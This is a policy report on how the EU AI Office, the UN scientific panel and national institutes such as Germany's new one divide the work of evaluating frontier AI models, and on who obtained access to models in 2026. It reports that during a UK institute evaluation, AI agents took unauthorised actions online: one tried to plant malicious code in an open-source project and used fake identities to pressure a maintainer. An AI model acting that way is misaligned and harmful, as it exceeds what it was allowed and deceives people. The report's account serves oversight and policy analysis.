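# Does the EU AI Office make national AI evaluation institutes unnecessary?

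## What the AI Office, the UN panel and national institutes can each do

An AI evaluation is a test of what an AI model can do and how well its safeguards hold. Testers might ask a model to find flaws in banking software, or try to talk it into helping a novice grow a dangerous virus. They focus mainly on general-purpose AI models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products. They are most interested in the few most capable ones, called frontier models. The developers of these models run most of the tests themselves, but governments also want results from people who have no model to sell.

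Few states can produce such results alone. The work takes specialists whom AI companies are also trying to hire, a lot of computing power, and the cooperation of the developer, who holds the model and can decline to share it. Britain has had a national institute since 2023, and Germany opened one on 31 August 2026. Four weeks earlier, the EU's AI Office gained legal power to evaluate models for the whole Union. The Office is the part of the European Commission that supervises providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act, the EU's 2024 law on AI. A Dutch or Spanish finance minister may reasonably ask whether Europe now needs both the Office and national institutes. Governments outside the EU cannot call on the Office in the same way, and have to decide whether to build an institute, rely on someone else's or turn to the United Nations.

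Arguments about who should do this work often treat four different jobs as one. Testing a model produces evidence about its abilities. Judging compliance means deciding whether a company has met its legal duties, and a missing document can be enough to decide this without a test. Advising a government on its own exposure means combining test results with information only that government has, such as the type and age of the software that runs its waterworks. Summarising published science means reporting where existing findings agree. The AI Office mainly judges compliance, though it has the power to test models when it needs to. The UN's scientific panel on AI summarises published science, while a national institute usually tests models and advises its own government.

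### How the AI Office can act on a model

The AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission and the member states. Marcelin (2026) calls this a "hybrid enforcement model" in *Enforcement of the AI Act*, a note from the European Parliament's research service. National authorities enforce the rules for most AI systems, meaning the products that run on models, but not for the models themselves. Article 88 gives the Commission alone the power to supervise and enforce the rules for models, and requires it to entrust that task to the AI Office (*Article 88 Enforcement of the Obligations of Providers of General-Purpose AI Models*, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya).

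The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments from July 2026, kept that arrangement and gave the AI Office more products to supervise. The marked-up text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) makes the Office the only supervisor of most systems whose maker also built the underlying model, and of systems inside the largest online platforms and search engines. The Office can inspect company premises when it supervises those products, but the articles on models contain no equivalent power.

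The law places the heaviest duties on providers, the companies that put models on the market, when their models have systemic risk. This is a risk specific to the most capable general-purpose models that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale. The law presumes that a model has systemic risk once its training has taken more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching that threshold or learning that it will. The provider may argue that its model is an exception, and the Commission can add a model below the threshold if it has equivalent capabilities or impact. Article 55 requires the provider to test the model, including with simulated attacks, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep the model secure. The AI Office checks this work after the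 provider has done the first round of testing.

In a hypothetical case, an American company with an annual turnover of 40 billion euros starts selling a model in Europe in October 2026. It trained the model with five times the threshold amount of computation. Within weeks, outside researchers publish evidence that the model can find and exploit flaws in the software that runs water-treatment plants.

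The AI Office could take this up on its own initiative, on a tip from an employee, or on a complaint from a company that builds products on the model. The European Commission's *Complaints channel for downstream providers using general-purpose AI models* (2026) describes the channel for such companies. The Act relies on the EU's own scientific panel, which is separate from the UN's, for early warning. ERA Portal Austria's *Commission sets up expert bodies to strengthen AI Act enforcement* (2026) reported in June that the Commission had appointed 60 independent experts to the panel for two-year terms. According to the European Commission, these experts also advise on which models count as posing systemic risk and on how to test them.

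*Article 90*, in the European Commission's online edition of the Act, says the panel may send the AI Office a "qualified alert" when it has reason to suspect that a model poses a "concrete identifiable risk at Union level" or meets the conditions for the systemic-risk class. The alert must set out the facts and the panel's reasons. The panel's procedural rules, reproduced in Springlex's *Article 18 Procedure to issue qualified alerts* (2025), require a simple majority of all members, so at least 31 of the 60 would have to agree to an alert about the waterworks. If they did, the AI Office would inform the Board, a committee with one representative from each member state, and contact the company.

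The AI Office's first formal tool is a request for information. Under the European Commission's *Article 91*, a request can cover the records that providers must keep, including test results, and anything else the Commission needs to judge compliance. The scientific panel can also ask the Commission to request information for the panel's own work. However, according to the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations*, the AI Office prefers to start with "technical compliance dialogues" and keeps its formal powers for cases in which dialogue is not enough.

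If the company sends back only a thin summary of its own cyber tests, the AI Office can conduct an evaluation. The European Commission's *Article 92* permits one on two grounds: to assess compliance when the information already gathered is insufficient, or to investigate systemic risks at Union level, "in particular" after an alert from the scientific panel, though an alert is not required. The AI Office must consult the Board first. The Commission may appoint outside experts, from the scientific panel or elsewhere, provided they know the field and are independent of every AI provider. Those criteria appear to allow it to appoint staff from a national institute.

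The Commission can request access to a model through an API, the interface other software uses to send it requests, or through further technical means, and the article expressly includes source code. The article does not mention the model's weights, the numbers produced by training that make up the model, so a company could contest a demand for them.

Timing is a more serious limit on the AI Office. Article 2 excludes research, testing and development from the Act until a model reaches the market or enters service, except for tests in real-world conditions. The duty to notify can arise earlier, during training, so the AI Office may well know that a large model is coming, but it is doubtful that it could compel the company to hand the model over before release. Access before release matters a great deal to an evaluator, because the developer can still change the safeguards or delay the launch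 if testing finds a danger.

Once the experts have reported, the Commission can use the measures in the European Commission's *Article 93*. It may request that the company comply with the general duties of model providers. It may also request measures to reduce a systemic risk, but only if an Article 92 evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern", so in our case somebody has to test the model before the Commission can request measures on that ground. It may also request that the company restrict sales, withdraw the model or recall it, and the only condition in the article is that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The company might instead offer to block certain requests and have the model tested again. The Commission can make such commitments binding and close the case.

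The European Commission's *Article 101* sets a maximum fine of 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover or 15 million euros, whichever is higher, for a company that withholds information or access. For the invented company, the maximum is 1.2 billion euros. The 15 million euro figure applies only to firms with a turnover below 500 million euros. *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* (Christoph, 2026) gives a lower maximum for withholding information or access, 1 percent or 7.5 million euros, but the article sets the same maximum for denying access to evaluators as for breaking the rules themselves. The Commission must first send the company its preliminary findings and hear its reply, and the Court of Justice of the EU can cancel, reduce or increase the fine.

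None of these articles sets an overall time limit. Christoph uses the EU's law on online platforms as a guide. Under that law, the Commission opened its first cases within months but imposed no fines in the first year. Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 generally have until 2 August 2027 to comply, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini.

### What the Code of Practice adds

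The AI Office should receive much of its information about a model without a formal demand, through the Code of Practice, a voluntary 2025 code that providers can use to show that they comply with the Act. Under Appendix 3.5 of the code's safety and security chapter, signatories bring in qualified independent evaluators, in addition to their own testers, for models with systemic risk. They may skip this step if the model is similarly safe to, or safer than, one already assessed, or if they have searched in earnest and found no qualified evaluator. Under Measure 7.4, signatories send the AI Office a report on each model with systemic risk. They attach any available reports from the outside evaluators, and must justify it if none took part.

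This makes third-party evaluators, organisations that are neither the developer nor the regulator, a routine part of releasing a model, which the Act alone does not do. But the company chooses the evaluator and can pick a private firm over a public institute. The report goes to the AI Office, not to the governments of the 27 member states.

Christoph, writing in May 2026, lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories to the code and describes Meta as the most prominent company to stay out. The European Commission says most of the relevant providers have signed. Meta must still comply with the Act and show by other adequate means that it does, and Christoph notes that under the Commission's guidelines non-signatories can expect more requests for information. But *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (Official Journal of the European Union, 2026), which enacted the July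 amendments, describes the legal effect of such codes as limited and states in its recitals that they create no presumption of conformity.

### What a member state can ask for, and what it may learn

Suppose the Dutch government reads about the waterworks and wants to know how worried it should be. Its representative on the Board will hear of the panel's alert, have a say before the AI Office starts an evaluation, and hear of any measures that follow. But the articles on evaluation do not entitle the Board to the test results.

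Market surveillance authorities, the national regulators that police AI products, have firmer rights. Under Article 88 they may ask the Commission to use its powers over models where they need this for their own tasks under the Act. Osborne Clarke's text contains two further procedures with deadlines:

- If a regulator suspects that a product under the AI Office's exclusive supervision breaks the law, it can send a reasoned request for action. The AI Office has four months to reply that it will act or to explain why it will not.
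- If a regulator cannot finish investigating a high-risk product because it lacks information about the model inside, the AI Office must supply within 30 days whatever it "considers to be relevant".

The 30-day procedure seems to suit the waterworks case, since national authorities still supervise AI that helps run critical infrastructure. But it will be of little use until 2 December 2027, because the amendments delay the main rules for high-risk products of that kind until then, leaving regulators few breaches to investigate. Regulators can also call on the scientific panel's experts for enforcement work, possibly for a fee, and can request the technical documentation that providers must keep.

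Article 78 requires a regulator to keep whatever it obtains in this way confidential, including trade secrets. When the AI Office takes up a regulator's request, it reports on the progress of the case without confidential details. The Office may use information it collects through its powers over products only for the purposes of the Act, which is hard to reconcile with passing a worrying finding to a defence ministry.

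Only regulators can use these procedures, so a cyber agency, interior ministry or national testing institute cannot use them unless its government has designated it as an authority under the Act. Legislators did not intend the AI Office to fill that gap, because Article 2 leaves member states responsible for national security. The Dutch government could learn from Brussels that a model breaks EU law or poses a risk to the Union as a whole. To find out how the model could affect Dutch pumping stations, it needs its own people who can interpret evaluation results and run evaluations themselves when no results are available.

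### The UN panel

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI has far more member countries behind it than the AI Office, but much less power. The UN General Assembly created it in August 2025 through resolution 79/325, which also set up a yearly conference of governments, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The UN chose the panel's 40 members from more than 2,600 candidates (United Nations, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a journalist from the Philippines, chair the panel. Members serve in a personal capacity, independent of governments and companies.

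The UN panel gathers existing research into assessments that any government can use. Fudan University's *First Report of the UN Independent International Scientific Panel on AI Released* (2026) describes the task as recording where scientists agree and differ, without prescribing policies, and notes that military AI lies outside the mandate. The panel cannot test models or demand access to them, and a General Assembly resolution places no legal duty on a company in California or Hangzhou. It would therefore have to wait for others to publish research on our invented model.

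The UN panel published its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, a few months after it first met, and the United Nations (2026) expects the first comprehensive report in 2027. The July report covers seven fields, from the science of AI to human rights and child safety. According to Fudan University, the panel found that models are improving faster than people can measure them. Public test questions may already be in a model's training data, some models may recognise that they are being tested, and companies know much more than outsiders do. The panel wants more independent third-party assessment and notes that many countries lack the capacity to assess or audit AI.

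The report is free and its authors come from every region of the world, so such a country can use it to check claims from a vendor or a larger ally, even if its ministries have no AI specialists. But a yearly synthesis, even with thematic briefs in between, will arrive too late for a decision about a model released last week.

### The national institute

Most national institutes follow the British pattern. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), founded in 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, is part of the government's science and technology department. It tests advanced models for dangerous abilities, tries to break their safeguards, and reports its findings to ministers and officials. Developers give it access by agreement, in some cases before release. It is not a regulator, so if a developer refuses, it cannot impose a fine or order a recall, and can test only what any customer can buy or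 what the developer has published for download.

Unlike the AI Office, a national institute does not need legal grounds to start an evaluation or have to consult a committee first. It can test a model because a minister is worried about risks to waterworks, and its staff can work through the results with the country's own cyber and intelligence agencies, who know which systems are exposed. A voluntary agreement can also cover unreleased models, to which the AI Act may not apply.

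A national institute that tests models by agreement depends on the developer's goodwill. The company can decide how long the testers have, which version of the model they see and what they may publish, and it can let the agreement lapse. In return, the institute can offer expertise in areas like biological weapons, where much of the knowledge is secret, and a government's confidence in the product. Whether that is enough depends on how much the company wants them. A large state with a respected team and a big market has more to bargain with than a small state with a new institute.

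## The arguments for pooled, national and combined evaluation

The German and Hungarian governments, the industry association Bitkom and the researchers who have written about Germany's new institute disagree on much, but none of them claims outright that the AI Office, or any other shared body, makes national institutes unnecessary. That claim is the strongest form of the argument for pooled evaluation, in which one body tests models on behalf of several states. If one team can test a model for all 27 EU members, having 27 teams run the same tests on it wastes money and staff.

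A shared body would make national institutes unnecessary only if it tested every model that worried any member state, did so early enough for the results to matter, and gave every member the full results. The AI Office does not meet these conditions, because it probably cannot compel a developer to hand over a model before release and is not obliged to share its test results with member states. It is still reasonable to make the more modest claim that states should do most of their testing together, and that a government that wants its own testers should be able to name the work that only they can do.

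### What one body can do for many states

A developer can turn down a testing request from Estonia or Portugal with few consequences. Refusing the AI Office is riskier, because it acts for a market that every large developer wants to sell in, and the Commission can fine a company that withholds access. In *How AI Safety Is Getting Middle Powers Wrong*, the writer Anton Leicht accepts that a market this large can change how companies build their models, since they can hardly develop separate ones for Europe. But he doubts that the pressure would hold in a serious dispute. He expects that if a rule became a real burden, the developer would seek help from the US administration and use its own economic weight, so "substantial future enforcement seems unrealistic". The Commission has had its powers over models only since August 2026, so there is little record to check that prediction against.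 Even if Leicht is right, a single member state would hardly do better, because it has less leverage over Washington than the Union has.

The shortage of experts also favours pooling. Bitkom's *Deutsches AI Security Institut (DE-AISI)*, a 2026 position paper, argues that the technical quality of the staff will decide whether a German institute succeeds. Bitkom wants Germany to hire a technical head with a top international reputation first, because such a person attracts others, and to release money only as people of that standard sign up. An advocate of pooling can agree that staff quality is decisive but argue that, if so few people can do the work, 27 governments bidding for them will mostly end up with weak teams, and one strong team would serve everybody better. But a joint team may not attract the same people. A researcher who would work on German intelligence material for the government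 in Berlin may not want to join the Commission.

Pooling would also spare developers from arranging access, technical help and confidentiality agreements for several testers in the weeks before a release. Martin Wählisch (2026), in *What Germany's AI Security Institute Could Learn From Other Countries*, warns that without a clear division of labour Germany risks "overlapping research, competing assessments, and confusion" over who must respond to a threat. But a second test can catch what the first one missed. Wählisch, who teaches international relations at the University of Birmingham, also suggests that the German institute could advise authorities on how to challenge assessments by AI companies or foreign institutes. It would be hard to do that without staff who can repeat those assessments.

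Tests can do harm. In July 2026, AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) took unauthorised actions on the live internet while the UK AISI was evaluating them. One agent tried to insert malicious code into a real open-source project and created fake identities to press a maintainer into approving it. The institute had deliberately given the agent internet access and had not actively monitored what it did. Its own team spotted the behaviour and made the incident public. Wählisch concludes that Germany's institute will need strict controls and an independent process for reviewing such incidents. The episode also gives some support to pooling, because each new institute that runs such tests adds to the risk of an incident, and a new team may repeat mistakes that an older one has already learned from.

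Hungary has put forward the most ambitious plan for a shared body. In October 2026 its government published an informal discussion paper to start an international dialogue on regulating AI more effectively. As Bede (2026) reported for the Hungarian news site 444, one of its proposals is a Frontier AI Safety Team of EU experts. The team would take part while a developer was still building and testing a model. It would assess the risks and could slow or stop the development of a model it considered dangerous.

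Zoltán Tanács, the minister for science and technology, promoted the plan on 1 December on his way into a meeting of EU telecommunications ministers in Brussels. He said Europe could act much more effectively as one than its countries could separately. He pointed out that Dario Amodei, who runs the American developer Anthropic, had just proposed something similar, with independent outside experts involved in development and testing. But Tanács thought that voluntary commitments by companies were not enough and that governments had to take up these ideas themselves.

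Unlike the AI Office, the Hungarian team would have a place inside the company before release and the power to halt work there, but both would require new law. Even then, the leading developers do most of this work in the United States and China, where an EU team could not order anyone to stop. It could at most make sales in Europe depend on cooperation, which again raises Leicht's doubt about whether the EU would hold firm. The plan also doesn't exclude national institutes. Tanács compared joint action with separate action by governments, and the EU team could recruit its experts from those institutes.

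### Why Germany founded its own institute

Germany is a useful test of the opposite view, because its National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to found an institute, when the AI Office already existed and was two months from gaining its powers. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the decision fulfilled a promise Germany had made two years earlier, at an international summit in Seoul, to support such institutes and the links between them. National standing also played a part. The day after the decision, Bitkom (2026) welcomed that Germany was drawing level with Britain, the United States and France.

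The institute that opened in Berlin on 31 August is a joint project of the digital and interior ministries (Invest in Berlin, *Berlin Gets Germany's New AI Safety Institute*, 2026). For now it is a "virtual" body that uses the capacity of two existing agencies. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), which regulates cybersecurity, handles model security, mainly the role of models in cyberattacks. The Federal Network Agency (BNetzA), a regulator that also coordinates Germany's national enforcement of the AI Act, handles other aspects of safety. The government plans to enlarge the institute in a second phase but has not settled its final legal form or said where it will be located.

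The mandate is also still changing. The council's decision dealt mainly with the cybersecurity challenges that advanced models pose for Germany. The August announcement added the models' opportunities and the task of passing security-relevant findings to business and civil society. Bitkom would limit the institute to large threats: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over AI systems, and mass manipulation. According to Wählisch, researchers at the German Research Center for Artificial Intelligence want it to also cover privacy, ethics and the use of AI in workplaces and hospitals. The wider version would overlap more with existing bodies, so it would be harder to defend against the charge of duplication.

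Pralle and colleagues base their case for national capacity on how EU law divides the work. Each member state is responsible for its own national security, while the AI Office looks for systemic risk to the Union as a whole, which is defined without regard to how exposed any single country is. If a model were unusually good at breaking control software that only German electricity companies use, the AI Office might reasonably decide that this is not a Union-level risk, while the interior ministry in Berlin would treat it as an emergency.

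Such cases are probably rare. A model that can break one brand of control software can usually break others, so most dangers to Germany will also be dangers to the Union, and the AI Office will have grounds to act. Countries differ in how exposed they are. On this part of the argument, Germany has a good reason to employ people who can apply test results to its power grids and ministries, but a weaker reason to repeat the tests.

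Pralle and colleagues do give a reason for Germany to do its own testing. Until it has built up its own capacity, they write, it remains "substantially dependent on what partner institutions abroad are willing to share". A partner may share late, withhold what its intelligence services consider secret, or never have studied the question that matters to Germany. However, a German institute would not end the dependence on foreigners. The Decoder's *Germany's National Security Council greenlights an AI Safety Institute* stresses how much the EU relies on American and Chinese models, and notes that both governments have shown they are willing to tie AI companies to state interests. The institute would still need such a company's consent to test an unreleased model. Germany would gain a second source of information and something to trade, since a foreign institute has more reason to share its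 findings with a team that can offer some in return.

Some models also fall outside the AI Office's remit, because it can evaluate only general-purpose models. Pralle and colleagues give the example of genome language models, which learn from genetic sequences much as chatbots learn from text. These models could help somebody design a dangerous pathogen, but they may be too specialised to count as general-purpose. A national institute can define its own remit, and Pralle and colleagues want Germany's to include such models, though they warn that too wide a remit would overstretch it. Lawmakers could widen the Office's powers to cover these models, but until they do, testing them is the clearest example of work that the Office cannot take over from national institutes.

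Leicht argues more broadly for putting the national interest first, though the argument concerns AI policy in general and not testing institutes. Middle powers are states with real economic or diplomatic weight that do not lead in frontier AI. AI safety campaigners have tried to influence American and Chinese developers through them, using EU law, appeals at the UN and draft treaties. Leicht thinks such methods worked best while mid-level officials could agree on technical rules out of public view. AI has since become a matter of high politics, and Leicht sees no way that Washington would let other countries dictate its choices. Campaigners also lose influence at home when they ask a government to use its limited leverage for a global cause. Leicht would have middle powers build defences against misuse and protect their economies, to prepare for models they cannot control.

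If Leicht is right, the AI Office's legal powers are less useful in practice than on paper, which narrows its advantage over an institute that has none. Leicht calls the safety chapter of the Code of Practice an effective tool, so the doubt is more about political will than about the design of the rules. A government that cannot stop a dangerous model also needs to know early what the model can do, so that banks and waterworks have time to prepare. But a joint European team could find this out just as well as a German one, and Leicht favours collective strategies for middle powers alongside national ones. A finance minister who accepted the whole argument might even spend the money on repairing old software instead of on testing models.

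### Whether testers should have power over developers

The German debate has largely settled on an institute without regulatory powers. *AI Security Institute* (2025), an entry in the German parliament's lobbying register by Kira, a non-profit centre on AI risks, called for an independent scientific institute and ruled out a regulator. Bitkom wants the mandate to exclude regulation explicitly, and the BSI has confirmed that the institute will not regulate or police the market.

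Pralle and colleagues explain that a company deciding whether to show an unreleased model to outsiders needs to know whether it is dealing with a scientific partner or a body that may later acquire regulatory tasks. This is a practical concern because BNetzA, which is part of the institute's present core, is also a regulator under the AI Act. If the institute tested an early version of a model and found that its safeguards against biological misuse failed, BNetzA could cite that result in asking the Commission to use its powers over models, where BNetzA's own supervision of AI products required this. Having supplied evidence against itself, the company might decline the next test.

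Bitkom adds that developers voluntarily give the British institute access to unreleased models because they benefit from its published research and practical skill. That is plausible, but Bitkom is not a neutral source. It says its more than 2,300 members include almost all the global players in the digital economy, and such companies have an obvious interest in testers without legal powers. Pralle and colleagues are more cautious and acknowledge that even a body of this kind may struggle to get access to models before release.

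Wählisch points to a drawback of this trust, which is that an institute that depends on voluntary access has a reason to soften its criticism. The company can also mention in its own reports that a government tested the model, but leave out what the testers found and whether they thought the company's response was adequate. A regulator is less exposed to this pressure because it can demand what it needs. But it may also learn less, since a company that fears a fine will tend to answer only the questions it is asked.

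The choice of legal form affects both problems. Pralle and colleagues suggest making the institute a GmbH, a German limited liability company, wholly owned by the federal government. Their model is SPRIND, the federal agency that funds high-risk inventions, which is also a GmbH. Federally funded bodies normally may not pay staff more than comparable federal employees, but SPRIND has its own statute that lets it decide for itself to do so where there are compelling reasons. The statute also lets SPRIND carry over part of its federal money into the next year. Bitkom wants a GmbH too, with a law that would exempt the institute from the same pay rule and later give it access to classified material.

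A separate company would move the testers out of the two regulators, but it would not by itself keep developers' secrets from the state. As owner, the government would appoint the director, could issue instructions and would have extensive rights to information. A developer worried about BNetzA would want the founding law or the articles of association to limit what information may leave the company. France has worried less about this separation. Its national institute brings together four existing organisations, one of which, Wählisch notes, contributes expertise in regulation.

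### Combining the two, and getting a finding to the AI Office

The German government presents its institute as a complement to the EU's rules. According to Pralle and colleagues, the government expects the institute to evaluate frontier models and work with other scientists, while enforcement stays with the AI Office and the national regulators. Bitkom asks for "close coordination" with the AI Office and wants the institute to build on evaluation work the British and American institutes have begun. Kevin Baum, one of the researchers behind an earlier German concept, wants "a roof with interfaces" to companies, standards bodies and authorities, and warns in CERTAIN's *Does Germany need its own AI Safety Institute?* against building just another centre.

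Digital Watch's *Policymaker's Guide to International AI Safety Coordination* records that ministers outside the EU also favour a combination. Josephine Teo of Singapore said that smaller states have to invest in rigorous testing and cooperate on safety standards that work across borders. Malaysia's Gobind Singh Deo wanted lasting institutions for AI governance within ASEAN, the association of Southeast Asian states, but argued that rules have no practical effect unless a country has a dedicated agency to enforce them. Germany can leave most enforcement on models to Brussels, but Malaysia has no AI Office above it, so a non-regulatory institute on the German pattern would meet only part of Malaysia's needs.

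Wählisch doubts that the German combination will work as it stands, because without a formal route from evaluation to action, the institute could produce impressive research that leads to "zero changes". Germany has yet to decide which authority can demand a correction, when the institute must involve the AI Office, and when the public should hear of a threat. This gap is serious, but "zero changes" overstates its effect. If the institute learned that new models could break into a common type of pump controller, the government could have waterworks replace it without asking the models' developers for anything. Wählisch's own list of what the institute should measure includes both better defences for critical infrastructure and changes that companies make to their models.

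Defensive measures will not always be enough, however. If a model gives novices real help with a pathogen, fixing German software will not remove the danger, and someone has to act on the model itself. Before release, only the developer can do that, and the institute must rely mainly on persuasion. After release, the AI Office has legal powers, but it has to learn of a reason to use them.

Pralle and colleagues propose that the institute share only general findings with BSI and BNetzA, without details about particular developers. If the same rule applied to the AI Office, the institute could report, for example, that the newest models can now guide a novice past a certain laboratory step. The Office could then question every provider of such models and run its own evaluation, without the company's confidential data leaving the institute. But few companies build frontier models, and if only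 one model on the market has the ability in question, a general finding would identify its maker almost as surely as a name would.

Findings can also reach the AI Office through the developer, because signatories to the Code of Practice already pass on outside evaluators' reports. If a company chose the German institute as one of its evaluators, the AI Office would receive the institute's findings under a rule the company had already accepted, and the institute would not have to inform on anybody. This route does not cover companies that have not signed the code, or tests that produce no report the company can attach.

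Germany could also borrow a practice from cybersecurity, where researchers who discover a flaw usually tell the manufacturer privately and publish after a fixed period. The institute could give a developer a set number of weeks to fix a serious weakness, and inform the AI Office if the developer released the model without fixing it. Some companies would refuse tests on these terms, but others might prefer a known deadline to the current uncertainty about what BNetzA may do with the results.

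Each of these arrangements requires somebody to control what information leaves the institute. That will be difficult while the institute runs on capacity borrowed from BSI and BNetzA, because the people who see a developer's confidential results may work for the regulators the developer wants to keep those results from.

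## Who gets to test the models: the record of 2026

A tester needs access to a model before it has any findings to protect. Supporters of the AI Office expect its legal powers to secure that access, while supporters of national institutes expect developers to grant it to institutes they trust, even without such powers. Both approaches may fail if the US government objects, because the leading Western developers are American and have to follow its orders.

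The best evidence from 2026 concerns Mythos, a line of Anthropic models that are unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws. Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April and gave Mythos 5 to selected partners in June. By early September, selected American organisations were using Mythos 5.1. Anthropic has never put Mythos on general sale, so testers could not just buy access.

### Spring: Britain tests, the EU asks

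Anthropic shared Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, a programme meant to give defenders a head start on attackers. According to The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus*, the programme's core members were 12 American technology companies, and about 40 other organisations also got the model. The UK AISI published its own test results about a week after the announcement. It judged the model a significant advance, but could not say whether Mythos could break into well-defended systems.

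Politico asked officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in Europe about Mythos. Only Germany's BSI confirmed that it was talking to Anthropic, and it had gained some understanding of how the model worked but had not been able to test it. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, would not say whether it was in contact with the company. The AI Office was in regular contact because Anthropic had signed the Code of Practice, but its director, Lucilla Sioli, told members of the European Parliament at a hearing on 6 May that the Office had not gained access to the model through those talks. LaCasse's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model* reported the hearing, which Anthropic had declined to attend because of the short notice.

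The Decoder concludes that Anthropic was willing to cooperate and that Europe lacked a counterpart at the same technical level. The UK AISI's record supports this, since it had tested at least 16 models by then. But Britain is also a close intelligence ally of the United States, which may have mattered as much as technical skill. Even the UK AISI had tested only three frontier models before their public launch.

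Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier responded that once the AI Office's powers began in August, the Commission would make sure it received access "if needed".

OpenAI acted sooner, offering the Commission access in May to a new model with strong cyber abilities. George Osborne, the former British finance minister who led the discussions for the company, made the offer in writing and said OpenAI had also begun to contact member states. The EU had no power to demand the model and no record as a tester, but OpenAI had a commercial reason to offer access because a rival was in trouble with European politicians.

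### June: the American order

Anthropic agreed in principle around 1 June to give ENISA access to its advanced AI security model. An ENISA official said at the time that the agency did not yet have active access, and Digital Watch's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to advanced AI security model* explains that the EU first had to set up security safeguards. The EU was therefore partly responsible for the delay that followed.

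On 12 June the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all foreign nationals, "whether inside or outside the United States". Anthropic had released Fable 5, a version of Mythos 5 with stronger safeguards, to the public three days earlier. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reported that the company switched both models off for every customer to be sure of complying. The government did not publish the order, but as reported it applied equally to a British tester in London and an ENISA employee in Athens.

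The order lasted 18 days. On 26 June the department let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 to a small group of cyber defenders and infrastructure providers, according to Fortune (2026), and on 30 June it lifted the controls altogether. Fable 5 went back on sale worldwide the next day. Mythos 5 returned only to a set of American organisations, and Anthropic said that, even with the controls lifted, it was still coordinating with the government on access for other partners, including international ones.

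*Why we have six months to regulate the AI* (2026), a commentary from the Brussels think tank CEPS, describes the EU as queuing for access to models that threaten its own infrastructure. It adds that the US government had just shown it could close the queue overnight. This account is fair but incomplete, because the British institute was already testing Mythos 5 in July, two months before ENISA is known to have had it. It is not public whether the US government approved the British testing in advance.

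### September: ENISA gets in, the UK AISI is left out

On 10 September a Commission spokesperson confirmed that ENISA had access to Mythos 5, following discussions between Anthropic and the Commission. Newman (2026) reports in *Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* that ENISA also had OpenAI's newest model, GPT-6 Astra, and had earlier received its GPT-5.6-Cyber. Some reports, including the CEPS commentary and an article by Euronews (2026), had said that ENISA was part of Project Glasswing by June or July. They may have counted the agreement in principle as access, or ENISA may have had limited use of an earlier version.

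ENISA had access to GPT-6 Astra within about a week of its release by OpenAI on 3 September. It waited five months for Mythos after Anthropic's first announcement, and more than three months after the agreement in principle. The Next Web's *EU cybersecurity agency is now testing Mythos 5 and GPT-6 Astra* emphasises this contrast. The comparison is somewhat too favourable to OpenAI, because Astra was already a released product, while Anthropic was deliberately withholding Mythos from the market. In both cases, ENISA's confirmed access came after the developer had begun supplying the model to others, too late to influence the original decision to release it.

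The British institute had a setback in the same week. The Financial Times reported that Anthropic had declined to let it test Mythos 5.1 before release, and the decision caused concern in the British government. *Anthropic Keeps Latest Claude Model From UK Pre-Release Testing* (Ticong, 2026) describes what the institute stood to lose. In 2025, Anthropic gave government researchers access to its systems at several stages of development, along with non-public configurations and internal security information, and changed its defences because of what they found.

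Neither side has given a reason. One possible cause is the unauthorised actions during the UK AISI's tests in July. Mythos 5 was involved in 17 of the 19 actions the institute recorded, and Anthropic later paused some outside cyber evaluations. Another possible cause is the American restrictions that limited Mythos 5.1 to selected US organisations, though Ticong points out that Mythos 5 was under a similar restriction when the UK AISI tested it. The British government said the institute still worked closely with Anthropic, and the company said it was trying to widen access to 5.1.

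ENISA does not appear to have Mythos 5.1 either, if only American organisations could use it. The Commission and Anthropic have not said exactly which configuration of Mythos 5 ENISA received. This matters for the results, because a model may refuse a task with its safeguards on that it could carry out with them off.

### ENISA's tests are not evaluations under the AI Act

ENISA got access to Mythos 5 because Anthropic agreed to provide it. Article 55 of the AI Act gives ENISA no right to a model, and Article 92 gives the power to evaluate models to the Commission. The Next Web nevertheless cites Article 55 and presents ENISA's access as one of the first clear examples of the system the Act was designed to create.

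The two kinds of test also serve different purposes. ENISA wants to know how such models affect Europe's defences, including whether they can help defenders find and repair flaws before attackers do. An Article 92 evaluation is for enforcing the Act. If ENISA found that Mythos 5 could disable a common type of water pump, it could warn the operators. The AI Office would still need its own evaluation before the Commission could request that Anthropic reduce the risk, and ENISA's terms of access might limit what it could pass on.

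The European Commission's *Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published on 7 July, announces a secure platform where public bodies and operators of critical infrastructure can try out models in simulated networks. ENISA and the Commission's research centre are to have it ready by the end of 2026. The plan states that the platform is for strengthening cyber resilience, not for checking whether general-purpose models comply with the Act. Participants must arrange their own access to a model and pay their own costs, so a Dutch water company that Anthropic had refused access to Mythos could not test the model there.

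### What the AI Office has done with its powers

The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to enforce the rules on models. More than 30 companies received them, including several from China, according to Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026). The questions covered copyright as well as safety. Providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions on their duties under Article 55, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

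Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's executive vice-president for technology, said in October that the requests covered security, outside evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. Constantin (2026) reported in *‘AI must remain under human direction’* that the security questions included whether models run in environments they cannot break out of.

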